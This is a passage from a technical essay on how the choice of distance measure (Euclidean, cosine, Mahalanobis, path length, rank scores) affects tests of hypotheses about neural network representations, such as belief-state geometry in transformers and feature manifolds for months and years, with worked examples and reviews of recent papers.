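| Which states are distinct | Histories grouped by what they predict | Any one-to-one map | Any distance that is zero only between identical points |
| Which states are neighbours | A plan that lists only the doors | Continuous one-to-one maps with a continuous inverse | Paths through a graph of nearby activations, if the states lie close enough together |
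| The order of the distances | Rooms more doors apart have activations farther apart | Rotation, shift, uniform scaling and any distortion that keeps the order | Euclidean distance with a rank score |
| Shape up to an affine map | Beliefs laid out in the activations by a linear map and a shift | Invertible linear maps and shifts | Mahalanobis distance by total covariance, on both sides |
| Shape up to rotation and scale | Months evenly spaced on a circle | Rotation, reflection, shift and uniform scaling | Euclidean distance with a cosine score |
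| Exact distances | Distances stated in units of noise | Rotation, reflection and shift, once the noise has standard deviation 1 | Mahalanobis distance by noise covariance, without rescaling |

The first prediction involves no geometry. *Predictive Holonomy and Minimal Completion of Coarse Dynamics* (2026) puts two histories in the same state if they give the same probabilities for what follows under every sequence of future actions. A state is only a label, and a network can represent the labels by any vectors that differ. Cosine distance can wrongly reject even this prediction, because it is zero between two vectors that point the same way, whatever their lengths. Testing the prediction doesn't strictly require a distance. Pohl and colleagues define *sensitivity* as the share of uncertainty about a feature that a response removes, and this share stays the same under any one-to-one map of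 the responses.

Neither the third nor the fourth prediction implies the other. An affine map, which is a linear map followed by a shift, can change which of two distances is larger. Bending a line slightly at the middle of three evenly spaced points preserves the order of the distances between them, but no affine map can bend a line.

Exact distances need a unit, and noise can serve as one. For example, a hypothesis might predict a distance of 2 in this unit between two states, which means a linear readout distinguishes them 84% of the time. Pearson, Spearman and cosine scores don't depend on overall scale, so the researcher has to compare the predicted and measured distances directly.

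In *Similarity of Neural Network Models*, Klabunde, Schumacher and colleagues (2023) survey ways to compare two networks. They require a measure to ignore exactly those transformations that one regards as making no difference. The same requirement applies when comparing a network with a hypothesis. If the hypothesis allows a transformation that changes the distances between activations, a test based on those distances can reject the hypothesis even when it is true. This is because applying the transformation to a network that fits the hypothesis changes the distances but leaves the hypothesis true.

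A distance can also ignore too much. Whitening by total covariance turns an ellipse into a circle, so it can't test whether the months lie on an ellipse or a circle.

### Neighbours and order

Lin and Kriegeskorte (2023), in *The Topology and Geometry of Neural Representations*, point out that a theory can predict how activations are connected without predicting a particular distance matrix. They call their method for such theories *topological representational similarity analysis*. One version links every pair of activations closer than a threshold, then measures the shortest path between activations along these links.

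This method still requires an initial activation distance. If we link rooms whose Euclidean distance is below 5, we get A–B, B–C and C–D, which form the corridor. If we link rooms whose cosine distance is below 1.5, we also get A–D, which completes the ring. We then count the links on the shortest path between each pair of rooms. With the Euclidean links, the corridor has a Pearson score of 1.00 and the ring 0.32. With the cosine links, these scores are reversed. The scores from the two analyses now differ more than before.

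A threshold can also link the wrong states when there are too few of them. Suppose a network places twelve months on a circle and then flattens the circle to a quarter of its height. The two months at the ends of the short axis become about as close to each other as to their neighbours, and with more flattening a threshold could link them directly. The loop is still there, but twelve points are too few to show it. With 365 days, the circle would have to be flattened more than a hundredfold to cause the same problem.

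Lin and Kriegeskorte tested what information is lost by thresholding distances, with fMRI recordings of 24 people who viewed 62 images. They tried to identify which of eight brain regions a person's distance matrix came from, using the other 23 people's matrices. Matrices that kept mainly neighbour relations worked about as well as those that kept more of the distances, while those sensitive only to the closest pairs worked less well. The results were similar for the layers of ten separately trained copies of an image network, except that matrices that kept more of the distances worked better when the researchers added a lot of noise. Neighbour relations therefore carry much of what distinguishes one region or layer from another, but these results are not a reason to use them to test a hypothesis that predicts full distances.

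If a hypothesis predicts only a graph, Lin and Kriegeskorte suggest comparing the graph with the untransformed distances, using the tie-averaged rank correlation ρₐ. This avoids choosing thresholds. They also warn that path distances depend on which states the researcher includes, since removing a state can lengthen the path between two others.

Predicting the order of distances becomes more demanding as the number of states grows. Four rooms give six distances and 15 comparisons between them, whereas twelve months give 66 distances and 2,145 comparisons. *Scalable and Interpretable Representation Alignment with Ordinal Similarity* (Soares, Gawade and colleagues, 2026) cites a proof that, under suitable conditions, the order determines the shape up to rotation, reflection, shift and scale as the number of points goes to infinity. With many states, a perfect Spearman score is therefore strong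 evidence about shape, and a researcher who uses a rank score to be lenient may be requiring more than the hypothesis claims.

Soares and colleagues also propose a weaker test of order, which counts how often two tables agree on whether a state is closer to a second state or to a third. With twelve states, a single badly measured state appears in a quarter of these triplets, so it can change the result by at most 25 percentage points.

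### Three beliefs can form any triangle

Affine predictions arise from hidden Markov models, which move at random between hidden states and emit visible tokens. An observer who sees only the tokens has a *belief state*, a probability for each hidden state. *Transformers represent belief state geometry in their residual stream* (2024) looks for belief states by fitting a matrix and a constant vector that turn activations into these probabilities.

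For example, suppose a parcel is in one of three boxes. If you are certain it is in box 1, your belief is (1, 0, 0). Certainty about box 2 or box 3 is (0, 1, 0) or (0, 0, 1). These three beliefs are the corners of an equilateral triangle, the *probability simplex*, which contains all possible beliefs. Every pair of corners is √2, or about 1.41, apart.

Suppose a network with two units represents the belief (*p*₁, *p*₂, *p*₃) by the activation (*p*₂, 3*p*₃). A linear readout can recover the belief exactly, since *p*₂ is the first activation, *p*₃ is a third of the second, and *p*₁ is 1 minus their sum. But the activations for the three certain beliefs are (0, 0), (1, 0) and (0, 3), and the Euclidean distances between them are 1.00, 3.00 and 3.16. The first and second beliefs are closest here, but another network could use (3*p*₂, *p*₃), which would put the first and third closest. Affine maps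 can turn the equilateral triangle into any triangle, so the order of these three distances doesn't test the hypothesis.

The same is true of any *k* + 1 states that span *k* dimensions, such as the four corners of a tetrahedron. The prediction can fail only if there are more than *k* + 1 states. Here, a fourth belief could be complete uncertainty, (1/3, 1/3, 1/3), which is the average of the other three. Affine maps preserve averages, so its activation has to be (0.33, 1). In a layer with 4,096 units, a fourth state's activation would have to match the prediction in all 4,096 coordinates.

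| Pair | Distance between beliefs | Euclidean distance between activations | Mahalanobis distance by total covariance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Box 1–box 2 | 1.41 | 1.00 | 2.83 |
| Box 1–box 3 | 1.41 | 3.00 | 2.83 |
| Box 2–box 3 | 1.41 | 3.16 | 2.83 |
| Box 1–unsure | 0.82 | 1.05 | 1.63 |
| Box 2–unsure | 0.82 | 1.20 | 1.63 |
| Box 3–unsure | 0.82 | 2.03 | 1.63 |

A rival hypothesis is that the network represents only whether the parcel is certainly in box 3. It predicts a distance of 1 between that state and each of the others, and 0 between any two of the others. Under Euclidean distance, this false rival has a Pearson score of 0.92 and the true hypothesis 0.53. Under Mahalanobis distance computed with the total covariance, the true hypothesis scores 1.00 and the rival 0.33.

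### Whitening both sides gives exact agreement

The perfect score follows from the algebra of whitening. Suppose a world model predicts the points *b*₁ to *b*ₙ and the activations are *x*ᵢ = *Ab*ᵢ + *c*. If this map is one-to-one on the whole line, plane or higher-dimensional flat surface that the predicted points span, then whitening the predicted points and the activations, each by their own total covariance, gives exactly the same distances in both sets.

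1. Put the predicted points in the rows of a matrix *B* and the activations in the rows of *X*, and subtract the average row from each. The constant *c* cancels, which leaves *X* = *BA*ᵀ.
2. Every column of *X* is therefore a weighted sum of the columns of *B*. Because the map is one-to-one, the reverse also holds, so the two sets of columns span the same space.
3. As the proof about equal distances showed, the inner products after whitening are *n* times the projection onto the space that the columns span. This projection depends only on the space, so it is the same for *B* and *X*.
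4. Inner products determine distances, so all the distances agree too.

The proof requires whitening both the activations and the hypothesised geometry. Suppose a network exactly reproduces a map of four towns at the corners of a 4 km by 1 km rectangle. Whitening the activations turns the rectangle into a square. If the researcher compares distances in the square with distances on the original map, the true hypothesis gets a Pearson score of only 0.53. If she whitens the map too, the score is 1.00. In the parcel example she could skip whitening the hypothesis, because the four beliefs already vary equally in every direction of their plane.

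### Unrelated information breaks the agreement

The proof also assumes that the activations contain only the predicted points. Suppose the parcel network has a third unit, with an activation of 0.001 when the network is unsure and 0 otherwise. The four activations are then affinely independent, so all six Mahalanobis distances become 2.83, which makes them useless for testing the hypothesis.

More generally, if the states differ along *k* predicted directions and *q* unrelated ones, the predicted directions account for only *k*/(*k* + *q*) of the average squared distance after whitening, however small the unrelated differences are. Shrinking the unrelated differences by averaging over more inputs therefore doesn't increase this share.

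Pohl and colleagues call the share of a response's variability that the feature of interest explains its *specificity*. Unrelated information lowers specificity but need not lower sensitivity, since a readout may be able to ignore it. In that case, regression can find the predicted directions, and the researcher can compare distances along those directions alone. But with at least as many units as states, regression can usually fit any hypothesis perfectly, so the researcher has to test the fitted map on held-out states.

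A more sophisticated measure of similarity does not avoid this problem by itself. Kornblith et al. (2019) prove in *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited* that if a measure is unchanged by every invertible linear map, it gives the same result for any two sets of activations whose vectors are linearly independent. The vectors are usually linearly independent when there are fewer states than units.

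Kornblith and colleagues also give an empirical argument against ignoring linear maps. They found that networks trained from different random starts had similar large principal components, and Euclidean distances depend mainly on these components. This similarity could justify adding a claim about scale to a hypothesis, which would make Euclidean distance a fair test. But the added claim would come from evidence about trained networks, not from the world model.

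### The world model's own distance is also a choice

So far, the distance between beliefs has been Euclidean. *Constrained belief updates explain geometric structures in transformer representations* (2025) describes the natural geometric embedding as the one that uses the probabilities as coordinates. This embedding is natural for drawing or averaging beliefs, but other distances suit other purposes.

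For beliefs about two hidden states, the Euclidean distance between (0.5, 0.5) and (0.4, 0.6) is 0.14, the same as between (0.99, 0.01) and (0.89, 0.11). The KL divergences, with natural logarithms, are 0.020 and 0.081. In the second pair, the unlikely state becomes eleven times as probable, and KL divergence weights such ratios heavily.

The choice of distance can reverse which of two pairs of distributions is farther apart, so a score based only on the rank order of distances still depends on that choice. The Euclidean distance from (0.5, 0.5) to (0.35, 0.65) is 0.21, which is larger than the 0.14 from (0.99, 0.01) to (0.89, 0.11). But the KL divergence is smaller for the first pair, at 0.047 compared with 0.081 for the second. Reversing the order of the second pair raises its divergence to 0.169, so the researcher also has to choose a direction or use a symmetric distance such as Fisher–Rao.

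We can also measure distances between next-token predictions. *Large Language Models Develop Belief State Geometry In-Context* (2026) describes the *emission matrix*, which turns a belief into next-token probabilities. If this matrix maps different beliefs to different predictions, the beliefs and predictions are affine images of each other. Their Euclidean distances generally differ, but by the proof above, their Mahalanobis distances are identical when each set is scaled by its own total covariance. In this case, an affine test can't distinguish activations that represent beliefs from those that represent only next-token predictions.

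The coordinates of a belief depend on how one describes the process. *Learning Hidden Markov Models Using Conditional Samples* (2023) uses the predictions that follow selected histories as a basis, and notes that, under certain assumptions, an invertible transformation relates such a description to the usual one. The number of dimensions can also change with the description. *Neural networks leverage nominally quantum and post-quantum representations* (2025) describes a process that no finite hidden Markov model can generate, but that a model with a single quantum bit can. The quantum model's beliefs lie in a two-dimensional slice of a sphere.

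Even one process with one set of hidden states can suggest two geometries. *Transformers learn factored representations* (Shai, Amdahl-Culleton and colleagues, 2026) considers processes made of several parts. A network could represent the probability of every combination of the parts' states, or represent each part separately. For five parts with three dimensions each, the first option needs 242 dimensions and the second only 10.

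The joint and factored geometries give different distances between beliefs about two hidden coins. In the joint geometry, the four certain beliefs (both heads, both tails and the two mixed cases) are all 1.41 apart. In the factored geometry, which has two probabilities for each coin, two of these beliefs are 1.41 apart if they differ in one coin and 2.00 apart if they differ in both.

When the coins are independent, adding joint probabilities gives the probability for each coin, so a linear readout can recover the factored geometry from joint activations. Finding the factored geometry this way therefore doesn't rule out a joint representation. Recovering the joint probabilities from the factored ones requires multiplication. Shai and colleagues also predict that the parts occupy perpendicular subspaces, which is a stronger hypothesis but doesn't determine the scale of each part. If the first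 coin's directions are stretched threefold, the distance between beliefs that differ only in the first coin grows from 1.41 to 4.24, while the distance between beliefs that differ only in the second stays at 1.41.

### Several distances for one graph

For a graph, the obvious distance is the length of the shortest walk, but Euclidean distances can't always reproduce it. In the ring, A and C are two doors apart, and B and D are each one door from both. If Euclidean distances matched these numbers, B and D would both have to be at the midpoint between A and C, but they are also two doors apart. So the Euclidean distances between a network's activations can't match the ring's walking distances exactly. Squared Euclidean distances can, because the squared side and squared diagonal of a square are in the ratio 1 to 2.

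Counting doors also ignores what happens in the rooms. *Bisimulation metrics*, which researchers use in reinforcement learning, place two states close together if they give similar rewards and lead to similar future states. If each state has one fixed successor, a simple version is

*d*(*s*, *t*) = |*r*(*s*) − *r*(*t*)| + γ *d*(*s*′, *t*′)

Here *r* is the reward, *s*′ and *t*′ are the next states, and γ is a number below 1 that gives later differences less weight. If there are several actions, the distance is the largest value over the actions. If the next state is random, the last term becomes the smallest average distance over all ways of moving one distribution of next states onto the other.

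Suppose an agent in the corridor moves one room towards D at each step and then stays there, earning a reward of 1 per step in D and nothing elsewhere. With γ = 0.5, the distances are 0.25 for A–B, 0.5 for B–C and 1 for C–D, although each pair is one door apart. C–D is also larger than A–C, which is 0.75. With these distances, the corridor's Pearson score under Euclidean activation distance falls from 0.74 to 0.64. A network that only predicts observations, as in the original example, receives no rewards, so one would have to replace the reward term with a difference in what the agent sees. That requires choosing another distance, between views.

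### A world model needs a map into the activations

All these distances are between states of the world model, so they imply something about activations only if the hypothesis includes a map between the two. In *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn*, Li, Viégas and Wattenberg (2025) define a world model partly through such a map. Their example is a robot vacuum cleaner whose activations can be converted into its position on a floor plan. The map has to come from a class of simple functions specified in advance, such as linear functions, because otherwise one could apply any function to the activations and call the result a world model.

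Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) prove a related result for algorithms in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*. If the map between network and algorithm can be arbitrarily complicated, then under fairly weak assumptions any network can be matched to any algorithm, including in how it responds to interventions. In their experiments, such maps perfectly matched even language models with random weights to algorithms. A hypothesis that doesn't restrict the map therefore predicts almost nothing about the network, let alone distances within it.

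A linear map in Li and colleagues' sense is still not enough to predict distances, because it goes from activations to the world model and can discard most of what the activations contain. If the parcel network also had the lamp network's day–night unit, a linear readout could still recover every belief exactly, but Euclidean distances would mainly reflect the time of day. To predict distances, we need a map from states to activations and a claim about what else affects the activations.

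The network's task sets only a minimum distance between activations for states that require different predictions. If moving an activation by one unit changes the predictions by at most *L*, states whose predictions differ by ε must have activations at least ε/*L* apart. These activations can therefore be very close only if the later layers are extremely sensitive. But activations for states with nearly identical predictions can be as far apart as the network allows, so the task doesn't determine the order of the distances.

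To test the corridor with Euclidean distance, a researcher could therefore state the missing claim, for example that the four activations lie at equal intervals along a line. The activations in the example fail this test because the distance from A to B is 4.47 and the distance from B to C is 2.00. The network might still predict correctly what lies behind every door, in which case the failure would be evidence against the equal intervals but not against the corridor.

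## Two theories that predict a geometry

Two recent theories partly specify the missing map from states to activations. One predicts that a linear map can recover a network's beliefs about hidden states from its activations. The other predicts that, for a concept such as month or colour, distances along a curve of activations match distances between the concept's values.

### Updating a belief

A hidden Markov model has a matrix *T*⁽ˣ⁾ for each token *x*. The entry in row *i* and column *j* is the probability that the model, when in hidden state *i*, emits *x* and moves to state *j*. If the row vector *b* is an observer's belief state, then the belief after seeing *x* is

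*b*′ = *bT*⁽ˣ⁾ / (*bT*⁽ˣ⁾**1**)

where **1** is a column of ones. The division makes the new probabilities add up to 1.

*Transformers represent belief state geometry in their residual stream* illustrates this with a process that emits 0, then 1, then a random digit, and repeats. Its three hidden states are "0 next", "1 next" and "random next". An observer who joins at an unknown point starts with the belief (1/3, 1/3, 1/3). The first token is the fixed 1 with probability 1/3 and a random 1 with probability 1/6, so after seeing a 1 the observer's belief becomes (1/3, 0, 2/3). If the second token is 0, the belief becomes (1/2, 1/2, 0). If the first two tokens are instead 0 and then 1, the observer is certain that a random digit comes next, so the belief is (0, 0, 1).

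The next token is equally likely to be 0 or 1 at the start, after 10 and after 01. These three next-token predictions are identical, so the distances between them are zero, but the Euclidean distances between the beliefs are 0.41, 0.82 and 1.22. A good predictor has to distinguish the beliefs because they imply different predictions for later tokens. After 01, for example, the token after next is certain to be 0.

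### Fitting a map to the beliefs

The theory predicts that a transformer trained only to predict the next token will represent these beliefs linearly in its residual stream. To test this, the researchers recorded the activation *a* for every possible input, calculated the corresponding belief *b*, and chose the matrix *W* and vector *c* that bring *Wa* + *c* closest to *b* on average.

They first used Mess3, a process with three hidden states. An observer's beliefs about these states form a fractal pattern inside a triangle. The fitted map recovered this pattern from the 64-coordinate activations in the last layer of a small transformer. But the paper also cites a hand-built transformer that predicts another process, RRXOR, perfectly without linearly representing beliefs about its hidden states. So a failed fit would not prove that a network doesn't track beliefs.

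RRXOR emits two random bits and then a third that is 1 if they differ and 0 if they match. An observer can have 36 different beliefs about its five hidden states, and many of these give the same next-token prediction. No single layer represented all the beliefs well, so the researchers joined the activations from all layers into one vector and fitted the map to that. They then compared the Euclidean distances between the mapped activations with the distances between the true beliefs, which gave an R² of 0.95, and with those between the true next-token predictions, which gave 0.31. In Mess3, the next-token distances also fitted well, because each belief gives a different next-token prediction.

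### How far the RRXOR result favours beliefs

These distances are measured after applying a map that was fitted to the beliefs, so they are weak evidence about distances between the raw activations. If the map fits perfectly, *Wa* + *c* equals the belief, and the distances must match the belief distances whatever the raw activations are. The 0.95 therefore mostly reflects how well the regression worked. The 0.31 is then close to the agreement between belief distances and next-token distances in RRXOR itself, which one could calculate without a network.

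The comparison would seem fairer if the next-token hypothesis also had its own map, but adding one wouldn't help to decide between the hypotheses. Next-token probabilities are a linear function of the belief, so they can be read from any activations that represent beliefs linearly. The better evidence is that the regression separated beliefs with identical next-token predictions, which would have been impossible if the activations contained only those predictions.

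Activations could still contain something else from which the beliefs can be computed, such as a record of recent tokens. Joining the activations from the layers makes this harder to rule out, because the regression has more coordinates to fit, and no layer of the network receives the joined vector as input.

### What the controls leave open

For Mess3, the researchers fitted the map on 20% of the inputs and tested it on the other 80%, and the errors were similar on both. When they fitted it to beliefs assigned to activations at random, it sent every activation to the centre of the triangle. These controls show that the fractal didn't come from fitting a flexible map to unrelated numbers.

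Neither control shows that training created the representation. The input tokens determine the beliefs, and even a network with random weights passes on information about which tokens it received. The original paper partly addresses this by showing that the error for Mess3 fell during training.

*Markovian Circuit Tracing* (Abdullah X, 2026) tested untrained networks directly. The processes had four hidden states and differed in how much each token revealed about them. Linear maps from trained activations recovered the beliefs with an R² of 0.93, 0.85 and 0.78. The table gives the error as KL divergence from the true beliefs, and its last column shows the error when a list of the last four tokens replaces the activations.

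| Information per token | Trained network | Untrained network | Last four tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| High | 0.0291 | 0.0319 | 0.0272 |
| Medium | 0.0246 | 0.0247 | 0.0114 |
| Low | 0.0029 | 0.0029 | 0.0004 |

The trained network had no reliable advantage over the untrained one, and the list of tokens did better than both. A likely reason is that when each token changes the belief only slightly, the belief is close to a weighted sum of the effects of recent tokens, which a linear map can calculate directly from the list.

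This doesn't happen with every process. *Erased, Rerouted, or Rescaled?* (2026) reports that beliefs were easier to recover from its trained networks than from an untrained network or the last eight tokens. Both baselines take little compute, and without comparing against them, a good belief fit is weak evidence that the network learned to track beliefs.

*Large Language Models Develop Belief State Geometry In-Context* extends the test to six open language models, which were given long sequences from 40 hidden Markov models they had not been trained on. For each combination of language model and hidden Markov model, the best layer gave an R² between 0.83 and 0.99. In Qwen3.5-9B, each map had more coordinates (4,096) than training positions (1,000), so only its fit on the 4,000 held-out positions counts as evidence.

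In two of the four families of processes, the activations predicted beliefs better than the true next-token probabilities or their logarithms did. However, the researchers then gave the models sequences in which each token depended on at most the one before it. In three of the four families, the researchers could still recover a surprising amount of the belief that the full process would assign to the same recent tokens. Part of the high R² therefore reflects general information about recent tokens.

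The researchers also moved activations towards a different belief, and the models' predictions moved towards those the new belief implies. Inserting a random belief didn't have this effect. But the next-token prediction is a linear part of the belief, and the paper leaves open whether the rest of the belief influences later predictions.

### A test on the activations themselves

Shai and colleagues tested one prediction without fitting a map from activations to beliefs. For their process with five independent parts, they counted how many principal components account for 95% of the variance in the activations. The factored hypothesis predicts about 10 and the joint hypothesis predicts 135. During training, the count fell to about 10. This network had only 120 coordinates, too few for the joint representation, but a larger network with 480 gave similar results.

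Because the principal components come from the raw activations, this result is stronger evidence about the activations' Euclidean geometry than a successful regression is. But it doesn't determine the distances between individual beliefs. It also doesn't distinguish beliefs from next-token predictions, because the two correspond one to one in these processes. *Beliefs in feedback* (2026) extends the theory to interacting agents, whose separate beliefs are parts of one belief about the whole system.

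### Beliefs about states and the states themselves

As in the parcel example, beliefs that are each certain of a different hidden state are all equally far apart, so the theory doesn't predict that a network will place related states close together. In *Planting a Latent Variable in Natural-Looking Text*, Jerpelea (2026) tested whether a network does so anyway.

Jerpelea steered a language model with one of eight unrelated directions at each token while it wrote ordinary text. The active direction usually stayed the same from one token to the next, and otherwise moved to one of its two neighbours on a ring. A small transformer trained on this text represented beliefs about the active direction with an R² of 0.49. A control network reached 0.41, although its training text jumped between directions without following the ring. Most of the belief fit therefore didn't depend on learning the ring.

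Jerpelea then averaged the activations for each of the eight states. The distances between the averages correlated at 0.45 with distances around the ring, and the first two principal components showed a ring in the right order. But averaging could have produced this result. Just after a switch, activations may still reflect the previous state, which is always a neighbour, and this would pull neighbouring averages together.

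When Jerpelea used only text from before the first switch, the ring disappeared from the first two components. A circle in the correct order still accounted for 38% of the variance between the averages, more than any of the other 2,519 possible orders. The average over all orders is always 2/7, or 29%, because a circle uses two of the seven dimensions that eight points can span. The ring was therefore real, but it explained only a little more of the variance than a typical wrong order, and Euclidean distance between those averages mostly measures other differences.

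### Feature manifolds

Modell, Rubin-Delanchy and Whiteley (2025), in *The Origins of Representation Manifolds in Large Language Models*, propose a theory of how networks arrange a concept's values, such as the months of the year. They describe a concept as a set of values *z* with a distance *d* between them. The network represents each value by a vector φ(*z*) of length 1. These vectors form a *feature manifold*, which is a curve if the concept has one dimension. The theory has two hypotheses:

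1. The map φ is continuous and gives every value a different vector.
2. For values closer together than some threshold, cosine similarity depends only on their distance, cos(φ(*z*), φ(*z*′)) = *g*(*d*(*z*, *z*′)²), where *g* is a smooth function that slopes downwards at zero.

The first hypothesis implies that the manifold has the same topology as the concept, so a cycle of months becomes a closed loop. The second does not constrain the cosine similarity between values that are far apart.

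The theorem is that every path along the manifold is √(−2*g*′(0)) times as long as the corresponding path through the concept's values. Here *g*′(0) is the slope of *g* at zero. For vectors of length 1, half the squared Euclidean distance equals 1 minus the cosine, so for nearby values

½‖φ(*z*) − φ(*z*′)‖² = *g*(0) − *g*(*d*²) ≈ −*g*′(0) *d*²

The Euclidean length of a short step is therefore about √(−2*g*′(0)) times *d*. The theorem follows from dividing a long path into many short steps and adding their lengths. We don't need to know *g*, because its slope at zero only changes the unit of length.

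The second hypothesis already includes the strong claim that a small step of a given size moves the activation equally far everywhere in the concept. The theorem extends this claim from short steps to long paths, but doesn't show that it is true of any network.

### Twelve months on a bent circle

Suppose a network represents the month at angle θ around the year by

(cos θ, sin θ, 0.71 cos 2θ, 0.71 sin 2θ)

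with 30 degrees between consecutive months. The first two coordinates form an ordinary circle, and the other two make the curve bend through extra dimensions. All the vectors have length 1.22, so Euclidean and cosine distance rank the pairs in the same order. To estimate distance along the curve, we can add up the straight steps between consecutive months.

| Months apart | Straight-line distance | Distance along the curve |
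|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.88 | 0.88 |
| 2 | 1.58 | 1.75 |
| 3 | 2.00 | 2.63 |
| 4 | 2.12 | 3.51 |
| 5 | 2.06 | 4.38 |
| 6 | 2.00 | 5.26 |

January is as close to July as to April in a straight line, but twice as far from July as from April along the curve. The twelve points give a good estimate of the curve's length, since the exact distance between consecutive months is 0.91.

The circle hypothesis predicts distances from 1 to 6 months. Suppose a rival hypothesis is that each month is related only to its two neighbours, with a distance of 1 to each of them and 2 to every other month. The Pearson scores are:

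| Activation distance | Circle | Neighbours only |
|---|---|---|
| Straight line | 0.82 | 0.92 |
| Along the curve | 1.00 | 0.67 |

Choosing straight-line distance would therefore make the rival fit better, even though the months form a perfectly regular loop. (With Spearman scores, the circle would still fit better, by 0.79 to 0.68.)

The circle's perfect score is less impressive than it looks, because with evenly spaced months, distance along the curve just counts steps. The score depends only on whether each month has the right nearest neighbours and whether the steps are equally long.

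The score also depends on finding the right neighbours. Modell and colleagues link each point to its *K* nearest neighbours, using the smallest *K* that connects all the points, and measure the shortest path along the links. In the example, two neighbours per month are enough. But if noise added one false link of length 2.00 between January and July, it would shorten 7 of the 66 paths. The January–July path would fall from 5.26 to 2.00, and the February–August path from 5.26 to 3.75.

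Modell and colleagues warn that such short-circuits can cause enormous errors and say researchers often have to remove links by hand. This can bias a comparison of hypotheses, because removing the links that look wrong for a circle makes the circle fit better.

### Colours, years and dates

Modell and colleagues tested the theory on two sets of text embeddings from OpenAI and on activations from GPT-2. They checked whether cosine similarity falls with distance for nearby values, and whether path lengths along the manifold are proportional to distances in the concept.

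For the 365 dates of the year, path lengths had a Pearson correlation of 0.97 with the number of days between dates, counted around the year. Cosine similarity didn't follow this distance for dates far apart, which the theory allows. The test on colour names used distance around the colour wheel and gave only weak support, even with pale colours, names that refer to fruits or gemstones, and some outliers removed.

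In GPT-2, the years from 1900 to 1999 were in almost exactly the right order along the curve, with a Spearman correlation above 0.99. But path length wasn't proportional to the number of years, because recent years were farther apart. Modell and colleagues then measured distance on the scale log(2019 − year), where 2019 is the year of GPT-2's release. On this scale, the step from 1998 to 1999 is 5.8 times as large as the step from 1900 to 1901, and the correlation was 0.99.

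A logarithmic scale is plausible, since people write more about recent years, but the 0.99 is weak support for the theory because the researchers chose the scale after the first one failed. Some scale always fits a concept with one dimension, because one can label each point on a smooth curve with its distance from the start, which makes differences between labels equal to path lengths. The theory makes a testable prediction about years only if researchers choose the scale in advance or check it on other networks.

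Both tests also required choosing part of the activation. The researchers kept only the first few principal components of the text embeddings and used a sparse autoencoder to isolate the years in GPT-2. They report that the remaining components often had clear structure too, so the full embeddings probably encode more than the simple distances they tested.

### Predicting inner products from word counts

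A third theory predicts the inner products themselves. Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues (2026), in *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations*, start with word embeddings, simple models that learn one vector per word from how often words occur near each other. Let *P*ᵢⱼ be the probability that words *i* and *j* occur together, and *P*ᵢ the probability of word *i*. With enough dimensions, and under a mild condition on the statistics, the inner product of the two vectors is

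*M*ᵢⱼ = (*P*ᵢⱼ − *P*ᵢ*P*ⱼ) / (½(*P*ᵢⱼ + *P*ᵢ*P*ⱼ))

*M* is positive if two words occur together more often than expected by chance. In English Wikipedia, *M* for two months depends almost entirely on how far apart they are in the year. The researchers prove that the principal components must then be waves around the year. The slowest wave, with one cycle a year, gives a circle, and faster waves bend the circle, as the second pair of coordinates does in the twelve-month example.

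They found that *M* falls roughly exponentially with time. The squared size of the wave with *n* cycles a year is then proportional to 1/(1 + π²σ²*n*²), where σ is the decay time of *M* in half-years. The twelve-month example, in which the second wave has half the squared size of the first, corresponds to a σ of about 1.35 months. Under this formula the second wave always has at least a quarter of the first one's squared size, so noticeable bending is normal.

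The theory also helps to choose a distance. Every month's vector has the same inner product with itself, *M*(0), so the squared Euclidean distance between two months is 2(*M*(0) − *M*(*t*)), where *t* is the time between them. Because *M* falls as *t* grows, Euclidean distance grows with *t* if the embedding contains all the waves. The twelve-month example had distances in the wrong order because its embedding contained only two waves. Keeping only the top few principal components can therefore put distances in the wrong order even when the full vectors have them in the right order.

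State centring can also distort the order of distances when the concept has two ends. Suppose the inner products between four evenly spaced years are 1, 0.5, 0.25 and 0.125 at separations of zero, one, two and three steps. Cosine distance on the original vectors gives the right order. After state centring, the fourth year is closer to the first than the third year is, with cosine distances of 1.51 and 1.56 respectively.

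An exponential fall also conflicts with the second hypothesis of Modell and colleagues. Their theorem requires 1 minus the cosine to grow with the square of the distance for nearby values, but here it grows with the distance itself. The Euclidean length of a small step is then proportional to √*t*, so the measured path gets longer as one adds points. A loop through 365 dates would be more than five times as long as a loop through twelve months, whereas on a smooth curve it would be only slightly longer. Comparing the lengths of the two loops would test which description is better, although noise in the vectors also lengthens the loop with more points. A real network also has too few dimensions for the curve to be rough at every scale. The 0.97 for dates doesn't distinguish the two descriptions, because evenly spaced dates give equal steps under both.

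Karkada and colleagues found similar geometry in the activations of large language models, but their proof covers only word embeddings, whose vectors don't depend on context. When they deleted direct co-occurrence between months from the statistics, word embeddings with 1,000 dimensions still placed the months in a circle, because other seasonal words, such as "ski", contain the same information. *Group-Invariant Statistics Determine Embedding Geometry* (2026) extends the theory from cycles to other symmetries, such as those between musical chords.

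### A fitted map or a path

The belief theory allows any invertible linear map between beliefs and activations, so it justifies comparing distances only after fitting a map or whitening both the beliefs and the activations. Because the manifold theory allows bending but not uneven stretching, it justifies comparing path lengths added up from small steps.

Each method can therefore accept activations that the other rejects. Suppose the months lie on a flat circle and the network stretches its second coordinate threefold. A fitted linear map undoes the stretch and recovers the circle exactly. But once the vectors are scaled to length 1, as the manifold theory requires, the step from January to February is 1.00 and the step from March to April is only 0.19, so the path lengths no longer match the calendar. Conversely, bending a straight timeline leaves its path lengths unchanged, but no linear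 map can straighten it if the bends make it double back within a plane.

Both methods succeed on the bent circle of months. A linear map can recover the flat circle from the first two coordinates alone, while distance along the curve uses all four. A researcher who reports the first result as a Euclidean geometry of the activations is describing only the coordinates that the map kept, which account for two thirds of the variance in this example.

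## How often each distance finds the true hypothesis

The belief theory and the manifold theory each justify a particular way of measuring distance, but many hypotheses come with no such theory. A researcher can then judge a distance by simulating data from a known hypothesis and counting how often that hypothesis gets the highest score. The resulting percentage measures *model recovery*, and guessing between two hypotheses would give 50%.

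### Simulations with a known answer

Gao, Chen and colleagues (2025) ran 1,000 simulations per condition in *No Universal Winner in Model Selection*. In the standard condition, each of 200 stimuli had 20 features and produced one response. The true hypothesis included all 20 features. A rival hypothesis kept 15 and replaced the other five with random features that had the same correlations. The researchers computed distances between stimuli from each feature set and compared them with the differences between responses.

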